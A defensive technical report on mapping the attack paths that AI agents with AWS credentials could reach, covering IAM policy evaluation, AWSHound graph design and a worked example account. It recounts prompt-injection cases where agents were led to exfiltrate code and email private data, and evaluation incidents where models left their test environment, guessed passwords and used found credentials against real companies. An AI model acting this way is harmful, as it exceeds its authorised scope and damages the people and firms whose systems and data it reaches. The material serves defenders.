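# Attack-path analysis for AI agents with cloud credentials

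## How an AI agent comes to hold cloud authority

Attack-path analysis is a computer security method for working out how someone who controls one part of a system could move, step by step, to a place where they could do serious harm. Defenders use it to find such routes before anyone takes them. The steps in an office network mostly run from machine to machine, while most of the steps in a cloud account (the storage, computers and services that a customer rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services, or AWS) are permissions. For example, an identity that is allowed to edit a program can make that program do things the identity itself is not allowed to do.

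AI agents are a new kind of starting point for attack-path analysis. An agent here is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls. The model receives a task, picks a tool (a web search, a database query, a command to the cloud provider), reads the result and picks again until the task ends. Software around the model attaches credentials to each call and sends it on. The provider checks those credentials but cannot see why the model made the call or whose idea it was.

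### The parts of a cloud account

Every action in an AWS account begins as a request, which the Identity and Access Management (IAM) service allows or denies. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, a request includes the action, the resource it would act on, the principal sending it, and circumstances such as the time and network address.

A principal is any identity to which a provider can grant permissions, such as a user, a role or a service account. An engineer's login and the identity that a nightly backup job runs under are both principals. A policy is a document that lists permitted or forbidden actions. For example, a policy might let the backup job read one storage bucket. AWS refuses every request by default, so a policy has to allow it. Several policies can apply to the same request, and an explicit denial in any of them overrides every permission, so a principal may be unable to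 use a permission that one policy grants.

A role is a principal with no password of its own. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* defines it as something others take on to receive temporary credentials. For example, an engineer who normally only reads logs might take on a "database repair" role during an outage. A trust policy attached to the role names who may take it on, in this case the on-call engineers. Temporary credentials expire, perhaps an hour after the engineer takes on the role. Long-term credentials, such as an AWS user's access key, keep working until somebody revokes them.

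A function, container or agent runtime also needs an identity to call other services, and the role it acts as is called its execution role. AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role* gives the example of a role that lets a function write logs and upload performance traces. Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on demand, takes on the role automatically each time the function is invoked, provided that the role's trust policy names Lambda. AWS acknowledges that developers sometimes grant a role more permissions than the function needs while they are building it, and advises them to trim the policy before the function goes into production.

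Secrets, encryption keys and deployment pipelines also carry authority in an account, although they are not principals. A secret is data that gives access to whoever presents it, such as the password to the customer database. An encryption key makes stored data readable and often has its own permissions, so a person who can copy an encrypted backup but may not use its key cannot read the copy. A deployment pipeline automatically turns a change in source code into running software. For example, a developer's edit to the payments page can reach customers a few minutes after it is merged. The pipeline must have permission to replace what runs in production, so anyone who can influence the pipeline has some use of that permission.

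### Where an agent's credentials come from

An agent that runs inside a cloud account usually gets an execution role. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* gives a sample permission list for an agent hosted on Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's agent-hosting service. The sample lets the agent fetch its own container image, write logs, call language models and request tokens that identify it to other services. It does not grant access to customer databases or storage buckets, and an agent doing real work needs additional permissions. Some of the sample's permissions are also broader than necessary. For example, the permission to fetch images covers every image repository in the account and region. Whoever deploys the agent needs far more authority, including permission to create, update and delete infrastructure, which can include creating roles or passing them to services. A coding agent that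 runs the deployment for a developer acts with that larger authority.

The runtime serves the role's credentials at an address inside the agent's virtual machine. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor running inside that machine can fetch them, and urges particular care because language models can generate arbitrary code. In practice, this means the model is not the only thing in the machine that can use the role.

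Another common arrangement is a stored key or token that someone pastes into a configuration file or the source code for the agent to use. Such credentials tend to stay valid for a long time and spread beyond where they were first stored. An SC Media commentary cites figures from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets. Developers committed 28.65 million new secrets to public code on GitHub in 2025, and 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in large numbers, but the second figure covers only secrets it had already found to work, and it suggests that owners often fail to revoke them.

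An agent can also use access that a user has delegated to it. AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* distinguishes this from machine-to-machine access, in which the agent authenticates as itself with no user involved. Delegation suits personal data, such as a calendar that the agent may read once the user consents. In AWS's scheme, the resulting token identifies both the agent and the user, so the service receiving it can take both into account. Delegation depends on someone verifying who the user is, but one AgentCore permission lets its holder obtain a token by supplying a user's identifier as plain text, without verified proof from the service that logged the user in. AWS advises customers to deny that permission in production wherever verified tokens are available, yet its sample execution role includes it.

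### How the authority gets used for something nobody wanted

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as the same kind of text, so anyone who can write to a web page, support ticket or code comment that the agent will read can try to place instructions there. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The outcome depends largely on the agent's permissions. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises a report by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that sells testing and incident response. Mandiant's testers targeted a company's internal assistant that managed code repositories and deployment pipelines. They convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a token for their own GitHub repository. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant copied sensitive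 internal code and sent it out. By this account, the testers persuaded the assistant directly rather than hiding text in something it read, so the case is an imperfect example of indirect injection. But the assistant broke no access rule, and it would have had the same permissions if it had been obeying a planted instruction.

Any program on the agent's machine can fetch the execution role's credentials, so a compromised library or plug-in can steal them without any action by the model. Help Net Security reports that in February VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found add-ons for the agent program OpenClaw that posed as automation packages but carried backdoors and credential-stealing software. A month later, Mandiant was responding to supply-chain compromises in which a criminal group stole credentials for AI services.

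An agent can do damage without an attacker, simply by pursuing its task. In one of Mandiant's case studies, an accounting agent fell into a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. Agents went much further in tests that Irregular, a security firm, ran for several AI developers in 2026. These were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the fictional company's name matched a real domain, and the test environment had an unintended internet connection. OpenAI, whose models took the same kind of test, says the models' instructions had ruled out internet access.

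Google confirmed on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during these tests in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that the model guessed passwords until it got in at one company, and used credentials it found in a public repository to open protected systems at the other two. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, a Bloomberg report, attributes the explanation about the repository to Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, who said that web searches for the company's name had led the model to credentials belonging to other firms. Her statement to the news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026), is vaguer and mentions only public information and guessed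 credentials. Irregular describes only one instance of a model picking up publicly posted credentials, so the count of two rests on Google's account as reporters relayed it. Google also says that the model stopped in all three cases, and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that the company did not regard the episodes as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

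*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a fuller account of Anthropic's models in Irregular's environment. It reviews 141,006 test runs, six of which reached real organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including a security company's malware scanner. The package took credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to go further into the company's infrastructure. The model treated this as part of the exercise, and Anthropic found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own. When the evidence showed that a target was real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, whereas an unreleased research model stopped after working out that the machine it had entered was in an unrelated cloud account.

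These cases apply only partly to ordinary cloud agents. The developers had asked the models to break into something, an instruction that an agent tidying up storage doesn't have, and Anthropic ran its models without the monitoring and filters that accompany its public releases. However, the models in these tests began with no credentials for the companies they entered, while a cloud agent holds some from the start. Such behaviour has also occurred outside Irregular's environment. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another firm's evaluation probed the organisation's site and impersonated its staff, without reaching private data.

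### Reachable is not the same as likely

Irregular puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Neither figure is much use to a company deciding what its own agent may access. The Record noted that Irregular gave no total number of incidents, and quoted Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who saw "a lot of marketing spin" in the firm's account. Even an exact count would describe only particular models with particular prompts, and the rate changes with the prompt's wording. Anthropic thinks a clearer statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet.

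The credentials in the public repository worked for anyone who found them, even on days when no model was looking. Attack-path analysis identifies what an agent's granted authority makes possible, whatever the agent intends, but does not estimate how likely any of it is to happen. A path from an agent to the customer database is therefore not evidence that the agent will take it, and the path stays open even if the agent has a good record. Leaving intention out is also practical because hidden instructions, compromised code and misguided persistence all act through the same credentials, so one map of what those credentials can reach covers all three.

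A map of what an agent can reach has to cover both the permissions in its own policies and whatever those permissions let it reach indirectly. Suppose an agent's only notable permission is to invoke a function that produces sales reports. AWS's *What's the difference between Lambda function execution role permissions and invocation permissions?* treats permission to invoke a function as separate from the function's own permissions. In this example, the reporting function runs under its own execution role, which can read the whole customer database, though the agent's policies don't mention the database. AWS advises customers to give an AgentCore execution role no more privileges than the users who can invoke it have, but an account may not follow that advice. A secret that the agent can read, or a pipeline that builds whatever the agent commits, can also give it indirect access, because the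 next action runs under a different principal with different permissions.

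## What the graph contains and which outcomes it looks for

Analysts represent what an agent can reach as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Suppose the agent in the sales-report example is allowed to rewrite the reporting function as well as invoke it. The agent, the function, the function's execution role and the customer database are four nodes. One edge runs from the agent to the function, because the agent can replace its code. Another runs from the function to the role it acts as, and a third from that role to the database it can read. A search that follows these edges reaches the database in three steps, even though the agent's policies still don't mention it.

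Much of the vocabulary for these graphs comes from BloodHound, a tool for mapping attack paths that began with Windows networks. The security firm SpecterOps maintains it, and in August 2026 released AWSHound, a free program that reads an AWS account's configuration and turns it into a BloodHound graph. SpecterOps also sells an enterprise edition of BloodHound, and its *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) announced AWS support for that edition. The company therefore profits when customers worry about attack paths, but this matters less for the graph's design, which anyone can inspect and dispute.

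### Nodes and edges

In SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), a node is any principal or resource that an attack path can pass through. For an agent with cloud credentials, the useful node types are principals, functions and other things that run code, secrets, encryption keys, data stores such as buckets and databases, code repositories, and deployment pipelines. SpecterOps observes that many permission tools treat a function as a detail of a principal, so an analyst looks at the function only after deciding that the principal is interesting. If the function is its own node, a search can pass through it to reach a role nobody had thought about.

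Repositories and pipelines often sit outside the cloud account, but a graph that omits them would miss where many paths begin. A SpecterOps product brochure (2026) describes a route that starts on an employee's Mac and passes through the login service Okta and then GitHub before it reaches an AWS role. The route is an illustration for a product that connects those systems, but a graph built from AWS data alone could contain only its last step.

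Each node also needs a unique identifier. Robbins (2025), in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*, advises against using usernames, email addresses or hostnames. For example, two AWS accounts can each have a role called "deploy", and a graph that merged these roles would contain paths between unrelated accounts.

An edge in AWSHound is a capability, something that whoever holds one node can do to another. The edge for replacing a function's code corresponds to one AWS permission, which is clear from the edge's name. AWSHound draws such an edge only if it evaluates the relevant policies and the result is "allow", so a permission that one policy grants and another blocks produces no edge.

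Edges are one-way, and Robbins requires them to point in the direction of access. If a user belongs to a group, the edge runs from the user to the group, because membership gives the user the group's privileges but gives the group no control over the user. Likewise, an edge for reading a secret runs from the reader to the secret, although the data travels the other way.

Robbins also advises modelling the authorisation system's decisions but not the mechanisms that produce them. For example, BloodHound draws an edge from a Windows computer to every user logged in to it, because someone with full control of the computer can impersonate those users. The graph omits the dozen or so parts of the operating system involved in the impersonation. The resulting graph is a set of fallible predictions about which actions the system would permit.

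### Which edges a path can follow

BloodHound's path finding follows only traversable edges. According to SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges*, an edge is traversable if whoever controls its starting node can take enough control of the end node to use the end node's outgoing edges. A help desk that can reset Bob's password can log in as Bob and do whatever Bob can do, so the edge from the help desk to Bob is traversable. Robbins compares non-traversable edges to closed roads, which belong on a map even though no route should use them.

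AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, of which 36 are traversable. The other 120 stay in the graph for people to query. One run over more than 500 AWS accounts produced a graph with about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million individual edges.

AWSHound uses a non-traversable edge to show that a role's trust policy names a principal. According to SpecterOps, the principal also needs permission on its own side to assume the role, so AWSHound has a separate traversable edge for when both conditions hold. The edge from a principal to an attached policy is also non-traversable, because another policy may have removed some of the permissions the attached policy lists. Both non-traversable edges are still useful. For example, a defender may want to find every role that trusts an outside company, even if nobody there can use the role today.

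Permission to decrypt with a key is also non-traversable, because it lets the holder read data but doesn't give them a new identity or a new place to act from. A path in AWSHound can therefore end at a key but can't pass through one.

SpecterOps is less consistent about secrets. AWSHound ends a path at a stored parameter because reading a secret does not necessarily give the reader a new identity. BloodHound lets a path continue when an identity can get secrets from a vault in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Each choice is wrong in some cases, because a stored value might be an administrator's password or the name of a mailing list. AWSHound can't tell which, since it never requests the values. It would be better to continue a path through a secret when someone has established what the secret opens, and to mark other secrets as unresolved. Treating every unknown secret as a dead end would hide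 paths through stored tokens, which agents often rely on for their authority.

The permission to invoke a function needs similar care. Someone who can replace a function's code can make it do anything its execution role allows, but someone who can only invoke it is limited to what the existing code does. That code may produce a harmless report, or it may return any record the caller names. Finding out which requires reading the code, which AWSHound doesn't collect.

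Ordinary path finding follows one edge at a time, so it cannot check whether two conditions are both true. BloodHound therefore adds a new edge wherever it finds a particular pattern in the existing ones, a step called post-processing. In a Windows domain, for example, two permissions to copy directory changes are harmless separately, but a principal with both can copy the domain's password data. Neither permission is a traversable edge, so BloodHound adds one that represents the combination. AWSHound does the same for a principal that can create a role, attach an administrator policy to it and assume it. It adds one traversable edge from that principal to the whole account and records the three permissions as properties of the edge, so that an analyst can see which policy granted each one.

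Containment is traversable in AWSHound because of that edge. An account's administrator controls what is inside it, so a path that reaches the account must be able to continue to the functions and buckets there.

### What counts as data loss

BloodHound's searches originally ended at identities. Robbins (2016) wrote in *BloodHound Graph Design* that paths always lead towards compromising a user or group, and SpecterOps's current documentation still defines an attack path as a chain of connections between principals. Control of a powerful role is worrying, but a company mostly cares about what somebody could do with it, such as cause data loss or make an unauthorised deployment. An analyst has to state exactly what counts as each outcome before a search can look for it.

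Data loss covers disclosure and destruction. Data is disclosed when a readable copy reaches a place its owner has not allowed, and destroyed when its owner can no longer recover it.

Disclosure requires the data to be readable, so copying ciphertext out of an account is not disclosure if the recipient can't use the key. But the company can't recall the copy, which becomes a disclosure if its holder later gets the key, even if the company has since removed the permission that allowed the copying. A careful analysis therefore records the copy and the key as separate conditions. Encryption doesn't protect against destruction, because anyone who can delete the stored file can do so without reading it. Losing the only key also makes the data unrecoverable.

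Data is disclosed when it reaches a place where its owner has not allowed it to be, so reading data is not always disclosure. If someone alters a function that already handles customer records so that it reads every record and then discards them, the records have stayed where the owner allowed them to be. Disclosure also requires a way out, such as a network connection, a log that other people can read, or an email tool. If a tool call returns the records to an agent that isn't supposed to see them, they are disclosed at that point, because the owner has not allowed them in the agent's working text.

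Mandiant's test of a code assistant, reported by Help Net Security, shows why an analyst should define the way out by who controls the destination. The internal code was readable and ended up in a GitHub account that the company did not control, so this was disclosure under the definition above. The testers had permission, which affects how much harm followed but not which steps were possible.

The company's network rule failed because it approved a whole domain, and GitHub serves everyone's repositories from that domain. The company's permission records would not have revealed the path either. They could show that the assistant could read the code, but the testers supplied the token that allowed it to write to the outside repository. A defender should therefore treat any reachable service where strangers can open accounts as a way for data to leave, unless some control distinguishes between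 accounts. The test is a single reported success, so it is evidence that such a path works but gives little indication of how often an assistant would be tricked.

Attackers can also use an agent's ordinary tools to send data out. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) describes testers who used a flaw in an application's access checks to plant a lasting instruction in another user's profile. The agent then emailed that user's private data to the testers every time the user logged in.

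Deleting a file does not count as destruction if the company has a backup that the same person cannot delete. Overwriting records with false values does count if no earlier version survives. Temporary outages and large bills don't count. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in charges also disrupted business transactions, and a search for data loss or unauthorised deployment would have missed both harms. A company that worries about such harms needs to define further outcomes to cover them.

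### What counts as an unauthorised deployment

A deployment is unauthorised if code or configuration starts running in production without an approval for that exact change that is valid under the organisation's own rules. Passing the cloud provider's permission check does not make a deployment authorised. Every deployment considered here passed that check, since a refused request deploys nothing.

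The distinction follows SLSA, a framework of requirements for protecting software from tampering before it reaches users. An early version of SLSA describes a threat to source code as a change that does not reflect the intent of the software's producer, including unauthorised changes by authorised developers. By the same reasoning, an agent whose job is to deploy software can make an unauthorised deployment with permissions it legitimately holds.

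A recorded approval can be invalid in several ways. The author may have changed the code after the reviewer approved it, so under SLSA any modification to the proposed change cancels its approvals. An administrator may switch off the review rule, push a change and switch the rule back on. One person may also control two accounts, or an account and an automated reviewer, and so approve their own work. Under a draft of SLSA, producers should track anyone who has permission to review and can also control a privileged bot. This guidance applies directly to a company where one agent writes code changes and a second agent under the same control approves them.

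Deceiving a reviewer is harder to classify. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, an older draft, places making malicious code look benign outside the framework's scope. It treats agreement between two trusted people as a proxy for the producer's intent, even when they conspire, because the framework cannot directly observe intent. One could instead define an unauthorised deployment as one the producer did not want. But then no review rule could close a path, since any reviewer might be fooled, and the analysis would report every route to production as open.

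One workable test of whether a deployment was authorised is what the reviewer was shown. Another draft of SLSA requires reviews to be informed and meaningful, and gives the example of a reviewer who sees only a cryptographic hash of a file (a short code computed from its contents). That reviewer has not meaningfully approved the change, so the deployment is unauthorised. It is also unauthorised if the reviewer approved an agent's summary that misdescribed the change. If the reviewer saw the whole change but missed a well-hidden flaw, the deployment was authorised, although the review was bad. Some harmful deployments therefore fall outside the definition. An analyst who wants to include them can keep the path and list "a reviewer approves the change" among its prerequisites, to show that only a person's judgement prevents the deployment.

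### The example account

In this example, a small online shop uses a coding agent that acts as role A. The agent maintains a function, F, that compiles a nightly sales report from customer records, and it uses a stored token, S, to push its changes to a code repository, G. Each permission in the table has an ordinary business reason and is effective, meaning that no other policy blocks it.

| Fact | What is true in the account | How it enters the graph |
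|---|---|---|
| a1 | A may replace the code of F | Traversable edge from A to F |
| a2 | A may read secret S | Edge from A to S, traversable because of s1 |
| f1 | A schedule runs F every night | Condition for replaced code to run without anyone invoking it |
| f2 | F runs as role R1 | Traversable edge from F to R1 |
| r1 | R1 may read customer bucket C | Edge from R1 to C, where a path ends |
| r2 | R1 may decrypt with C's key | Edge from R1 to the key, where a path ends |
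| e1 | F can send traffic out of the account | Condition for data to leave |
| s1 | S is a token that can push to repository G | Traversable edge from S to G |
| g1 | A push to any branch of G starts a pipeline that runs that branch's scripts | Traversable edge from G to the pipeline |
| g2 | Role R2 trusts the pipeline from any branch | Traversable edge from the pipeline to R2 |
| d1 | R2 may replace production service D | Edge from R2 to D, where a path ends |
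| d2 | R2 may replace the code of F | Traversable edge from R2 to F |

A thirteenth fact, c1, is that a group of outside contractors may also read S. The graph includes it because a company that worries about its agent can easily forget that other people have the same access. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* cites a case at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with repository access pushed a change that redirected funds to themselves. According to SLSA, review by a second person could have caught the change.

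Fact g2 looks like an exception to the rule that a trust policy alone does not grant access. The pipeline belongs to an outside service and has no AWS policy governing whether it can take on the role. Instead, it presents a signed token, which AWS checks against the role's trust policy. SpecterOps' *GH_CanAssumeIdentity* marks the edge from a GitHub repository, branch or environment to a trusted AWS role as traversable, since anyone who can run a workflow there can obtain such a token.

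No single tool described here would collect all of these facts. AWSHound can supply a1, f2 and the decryption permission in r2. It can supply r1 only if someone turns on its collector for storage buckets, which is off by default because it usually takes the most resources to run. It can find a2 if the shop keeps S in AWS's Parameter Store, but it has no collector for Secrets Manager, the other common place. It does not model networks or read secret values, so a person has to add e1 and s1 by hand. Its list of collectors does not include schedules, so it also misses f1.

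BloodHound's designers faced a similar gap because they could not collect firewall rules. Robbins says they kept the edges for moving between computers anyway and accepted that firewalls would make some of them false. For e1, the equivalent choice is to assume that F can send traffic out until someone has checked. If that assumption is wrong, some investigation is wasted, but assuming the opposite could remove a real disclosure path from the results.

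Here, disclosure means that a readable copy of the records in C reaches a place the shop has not allowed. Under the given facts, nobody can delete C or its key, so the search for data loss looks only for disclosure. Unauthorised deployment means that D starts running a change that lacks a valid approval. Replacing F's code counts as a step towards an outcome rather than an outcome itself, even though F also does real work for the shop, because otherwise a1 would mean that the agent had already reached an outcome before the search began.

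The main branch of G requires a review before anyone can merge a change into it. Facts g1 and g2 hold for every branch, including those that nobody reviews.

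## When a written permission is a real one

Every permission in the table for the shop was effective by assumption, but in a real account someone has to check which permissions are effective. If a graph contains an edge for a permission that AWS would refuse, every path through that edge is false. A missing edge for a permission that AWS would grant may lead a defender to believe that an agent is contained when it isn't.

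SpecterOps treats a permission as the answer to whether a particular principal can perform a particular action on a particular resource in a particular request context. Changing any one of these four parts can change the answer. Role A can replace the code of F, for example, but perhaps not the code of another function, and perhaps only from the office network. An edge therefore needs an answer that covers all four parts, and "A can update functions" is too vague.

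### How AWS reaches a decision

AWS first checks every policy that applies to a request for an explicit denial. If it finds none, it then checks whether those policies allow the request (AWS, 2025). An account's root user is the only principal that doesn't need a policy to allow its requests.

Identity policies are the ones attached to a principal, either directly or through a group. AWS pools them, so one allow in any of them is enough. Other policies set limits and grant nothing themselves. A permissions boundary sets the most that one principal's own policies can give it. A service control policy sets the most that the principals in an account can do, and a company can attach it to its whole organisation, to a group of accounts or to a single account. Policies at the same level pool their allows, but an action has to survive every level. For a request within one account that relies on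 the principal's own policies, the result is

effective permissions = (I₁ ∪ I₂ ∪ …) ∩ B ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … − D

where each I is what one identity policy allows, B is what the boundary allows, each S is what the service control policies at one level allow, and D is everything that any policy explicitly denies. If there is no boundary, B drops out.

Whoever takes on a role can also supply a session policy, which further limits permissions for that session only. Two sessions of the same role can therefore have different permissions, and the role's stored policies don't show the difference.

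A resource control policy limits what anyone can do to an account's resources. AWS attaches one that allows everything and nobody can detach it, so in practice only the denials in these policies have any effect, and the policies belong in D. They matter most for outsiders, such as a contractor working from their own AWS account, because the shop's service control policies restrict only the shop's own principals.

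### When the resource has a policy of its own

Buckets, functions, roles and keys can also have policies, and how AWS combines these with the principal's policies depends on the service. SpecterOps built the following rules into AWSHound.

| Request | Principal in the same account | Principal in another account |
|---|---|---|
| Take on a role | The principal's policies and the trust policy must both allow it | Both must allow it |
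| Use a storage bucket | Either the principal's policies or the bucket's policy is enough | Both must allow it |
| Use a function | Either the principal's policies or the function's policy is enough | Both must allow it |
| Use an encryption key | The key's policy decides, or lets other policies decide | AWSHound draws no edge |

An explicit denial on either side still overrides any permission. For some other services, including virtual machines, AWSHound checks only the principal's policies and considers only principals in the resource's own account.

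Because of the "either" rule, an agent's own policies are an incomplete record of its direct access. The policy on bucket C could name role A, which would let A fetch the stored customer files even though nothing attached to A mentions C, but A would still need the key to read them.

A bucket policy can also allow actions that a permissions boundary omits. AWS evaluates resource policies before boundaries, and within one account an allow in a resource policy can be enough to grant the request. If the bucket policy names a user or a specific role session, a boundary that merely omits the action does not block the request. The boundary normally still applies if the policy names the role itself. Anyone who relies on a boundary to contain an agent therefore has to read the resource policies too.

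AWSHound's rule for taking on roles may be too strict. AWS requires the role's trust policy to allow the request, but it also says that when a resource policy grants access directly to a user in the same account, the user's own policies don't have to grant it too. On that reading, a trust policy that names an engineer's login lets her take on the role without any permission of her own, and AWSHound would miss the edge.

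For keys, AWSHound checks three layers in order and stops at the first that matches. The key's policy may itself determine whether the request is allowed. It may instead delegate authority to the account, in which case the principal's identity policies determine the result. If neither applies, a grant (a separate record attached to the key) can permit the operations it names. Facts r1 and r2 in the shop therefore need different evidence. An allow in R1's own policies shows that R1 may read C, provided that nothing narrows or denies it. A similar allow for decryption has no effect unless the key's policy delegates authority to the account.

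Requests between accounts go through two evaluations, one in each account, and AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* requires both to end in an allow. It is tempting to check each policy separately and then combine the verdicts, but Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show that this gives wrong answers. In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read a bucket called Photo in account 222. The bucket's policy grants access to account 111 as a whole, and Ace's own policy allows the reading. AWS permits the request, because account 111 receives the access and passes it on to Ace. Yet the bucket's policy, checked alone with Ace as the requester, doesn't match. The correct calculation tests that policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account:

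allowed = (Ace's policy allows it) and (the bucket's policy allows Ace, or allows account 111)

provided that no policy denies the request. If either Ace's policy or the bucket's policy is missing, AWS refuses.

Trusting a whole account lets that account's administrators choose who gets in, and SpecterOps points out that this can include principals created after the policy was written. If the shop let a contractor's account read secret S, the contractor could later pass that access to an agent of its own without any change to the shop's policies.

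Barnett and colleagues, who work at AWS, compared their model with the real authorisation engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies, and the two agreed every time. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation. It missed two unusual cases, and AWS has since changed the documentation. Outsiders who build an evaluator can't see the engine's code and have to rely on that documentation and on experiments, so their graphs will probably contain some small errors.

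### A permission that disappears without a denial

SpecterOps illustrates the effect of a boundary with a deployment role called ci-deploy-role. Its identity policy allows it to create functions, replace their code and pass roles, all on any resource. Passing a role means assigning it to a service, such as a new function that then runs under that role. With these permissions, the deployment role could create a function that runs as an administrator and give it code to do anything an administrator can do.

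The deployment role also has a permissions boundary, which does not mention passing roles.

| Action | Identity policy | Boundary | Effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create functions | Allows | Allows | Yes |
| Replace a function's code | Allows | Allows | Yes |
| Pass a role | Allows | Doesn't mention it | No |
| Write logs | Doesn't mention it | Allows | No |

AWSHound therefore doesn't draw an edge for passing a role. The identity policy still lists the permission and there is no explicit deny, so someone who reads only that policy would report an escalation that doesn't exist.

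AWS's error messages give limited help with such cases. AWS's *Evaluation* reference distinguishes an explicit denial, where a policy forbids the action, from an implicit one, where no policy allows it. Since January 2026, the error messages described by AWS (2026) have identified the exact policy behind an explicit denial, but this example has no such policy.

If somebody adds role-passing to the permissions boundary, the deployment role can escalate again, even though its identity policy hasn't changed. An attack graph is therefore out of date after a change to any policy used to build it, including policies that another team maintains.

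The boundary still lets the deployment role replace the code of any existing function. If one of those functions already runs as an administrator, the deployment role can take it over without passing a role. SpecterOps's example doesn't cover this, but facts a1 and f2 in the shop have the same form. A boundary can close one path and leave open another to the same target, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

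### Conditions that nobody can check in advance

A policy can make a permission depend on facts that exist only when a request arrives, such as its source network address, whether the user logged in with a second factor, or a tag the caller attaches. A tool that evaluates stored policies has no request to inspect. SpecterOps argues that to evaluate such conditions honestly, the tool must be able to return "unknown" as well as true or false, and must have a rule for handling unknowns.

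Suppose A's policy allows it to read secret S, but an organisation policy denies reading secrets from outside the office network. A can then read S only if the agent's request comes from inside that network. A tool that doesn't know where the request comes from can assume it comes from inside and draw an edge from A to S, or assume it comes from outside and leave the edge out. AWSHound assumes whichever case favours the attacker, so it keeps allows that it cannot disprove and drops denials that it cannot confirm. SpecterOps accepts that the resulting paths are hypothetical until someone checks the conditions.

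This is the better default for an agent, for the same reason that the shop's graph shows F as able to send traffic out until someone has checked. A defender deciding what to fix first may still want to start with the paths that work regardless of the request's details. AWSHound stores the conditions as edge properties, so a reader can separate those paths from the ones that need a particular address or tag.

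Asking who controls the value that a condition checks clarifies many unknowns. A caller chooses the tags on its own request, so a condition on such a tag does little to stop a caller who knows the right one. In SpecterOps's demonstration account, a role can enter the next account only by presenting an external ID, a value the two sides have agreed on. The same role can read that value from Parameter Store, so the condition doesn't stop it.

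Other conditions can block an agent. *How an IAM Request Actually Gets Authorized*, by decodeops, gives the example of a new organisation policy that denies storage requests from roles in other accounts unless the caller has used a second factor. A function has no second factor, so the policy blocks it every time. An analyst can't know in general whether a principal has used a second factor, but does know that this function hasn't, and neither has an agent that runs unattended under an execution role. A coding agent that borrows a developer's session may meet the condition, since the developer may have used a second factor to log in.

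AWSHound handles missing policy documents inconsistently. If it can't collect a key's policy, it treats the key as unusable by anyone, so a missing decryption edge may only mean that the policy wasn't collected. If the user skips the collector for organisation policies, AWSHound evaluates the account without those limits and reports permissions that they would have removed.

### Tools that map and tools that evaluate

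Some tools record relations between principals and resources without working out whether AWS would let the principal act on the resource. According to SpecterOps, these include Cartography, an open-source inventory of systems on more than 30 platforms, and IAMhounddog, which looks for privilege escalation in a single AWS account. Such records can still be useful, because a company doesn't need every permission evaluated to learn which systems exist or which teams' accounts are connected.

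Reading such a map as a list of attack paths leads to errors. A tool that looks only at identity policies would report an escalation that ci-deploy-role doesn't have, and it would miss access that only a bucket policy grants. An Amazon paper, *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, likewise says that third-party tools that match patterns in policy text produce both false alarms and misses. Both companies are describing alternatives to their own software, and neither gives a measured error rate, but the bucket and boundary examples show how each kind of error arises.

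SpecterOps is more cautious about PMapper, an older open-source tool whose own evaluator accounts for service control policies, because it hasn't tested how thorough that evaluator is. It is less cautious in announcing the paid edition of its own product, BloodHound, where it says that analysis of escalation edges keeps false positives near zero but gives no figure. If the paid edition resolves unknown conditions the way AWSHound does, some of its paths will fail when someone tries them.

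Evaluating permissions also takes more work than mapping them. In SpecterOps's run over more than 500 accounts, building the edges took 13 of the about 15 minutes, because each edge required an authorisation decision.

AWS has a policy simulator for testing individual requests. Users can submit lists of actions and resources together, according to AWS's command reference, so SpecterOps understates the tool when it describes it as answering for one action, one principal and one account at a time. The consultancy Classmethod tried out an update of 30 July 2026 and covers simulation across accounts and with organisation policies in *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator* (2026) describes an option to leave out chosen policies, which lets an administrator see whether a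 request would succeed without a particular denial. The simulator is therefore a good way to check a single doubtful edge, but it doesn't find chains, because the user has to know which requests to test.

### Proving what a policy allows

Testing requests one by one can't cover every principal, resource and condition. AWS's Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), describe, instead translates a policy into a logical formula:

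allowed = (A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …)

Each A stands for one allow statement and each D for one deny statement, written as constraints on the principal, action, resource and conditions. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then determines whether any request could satisfy the formula.

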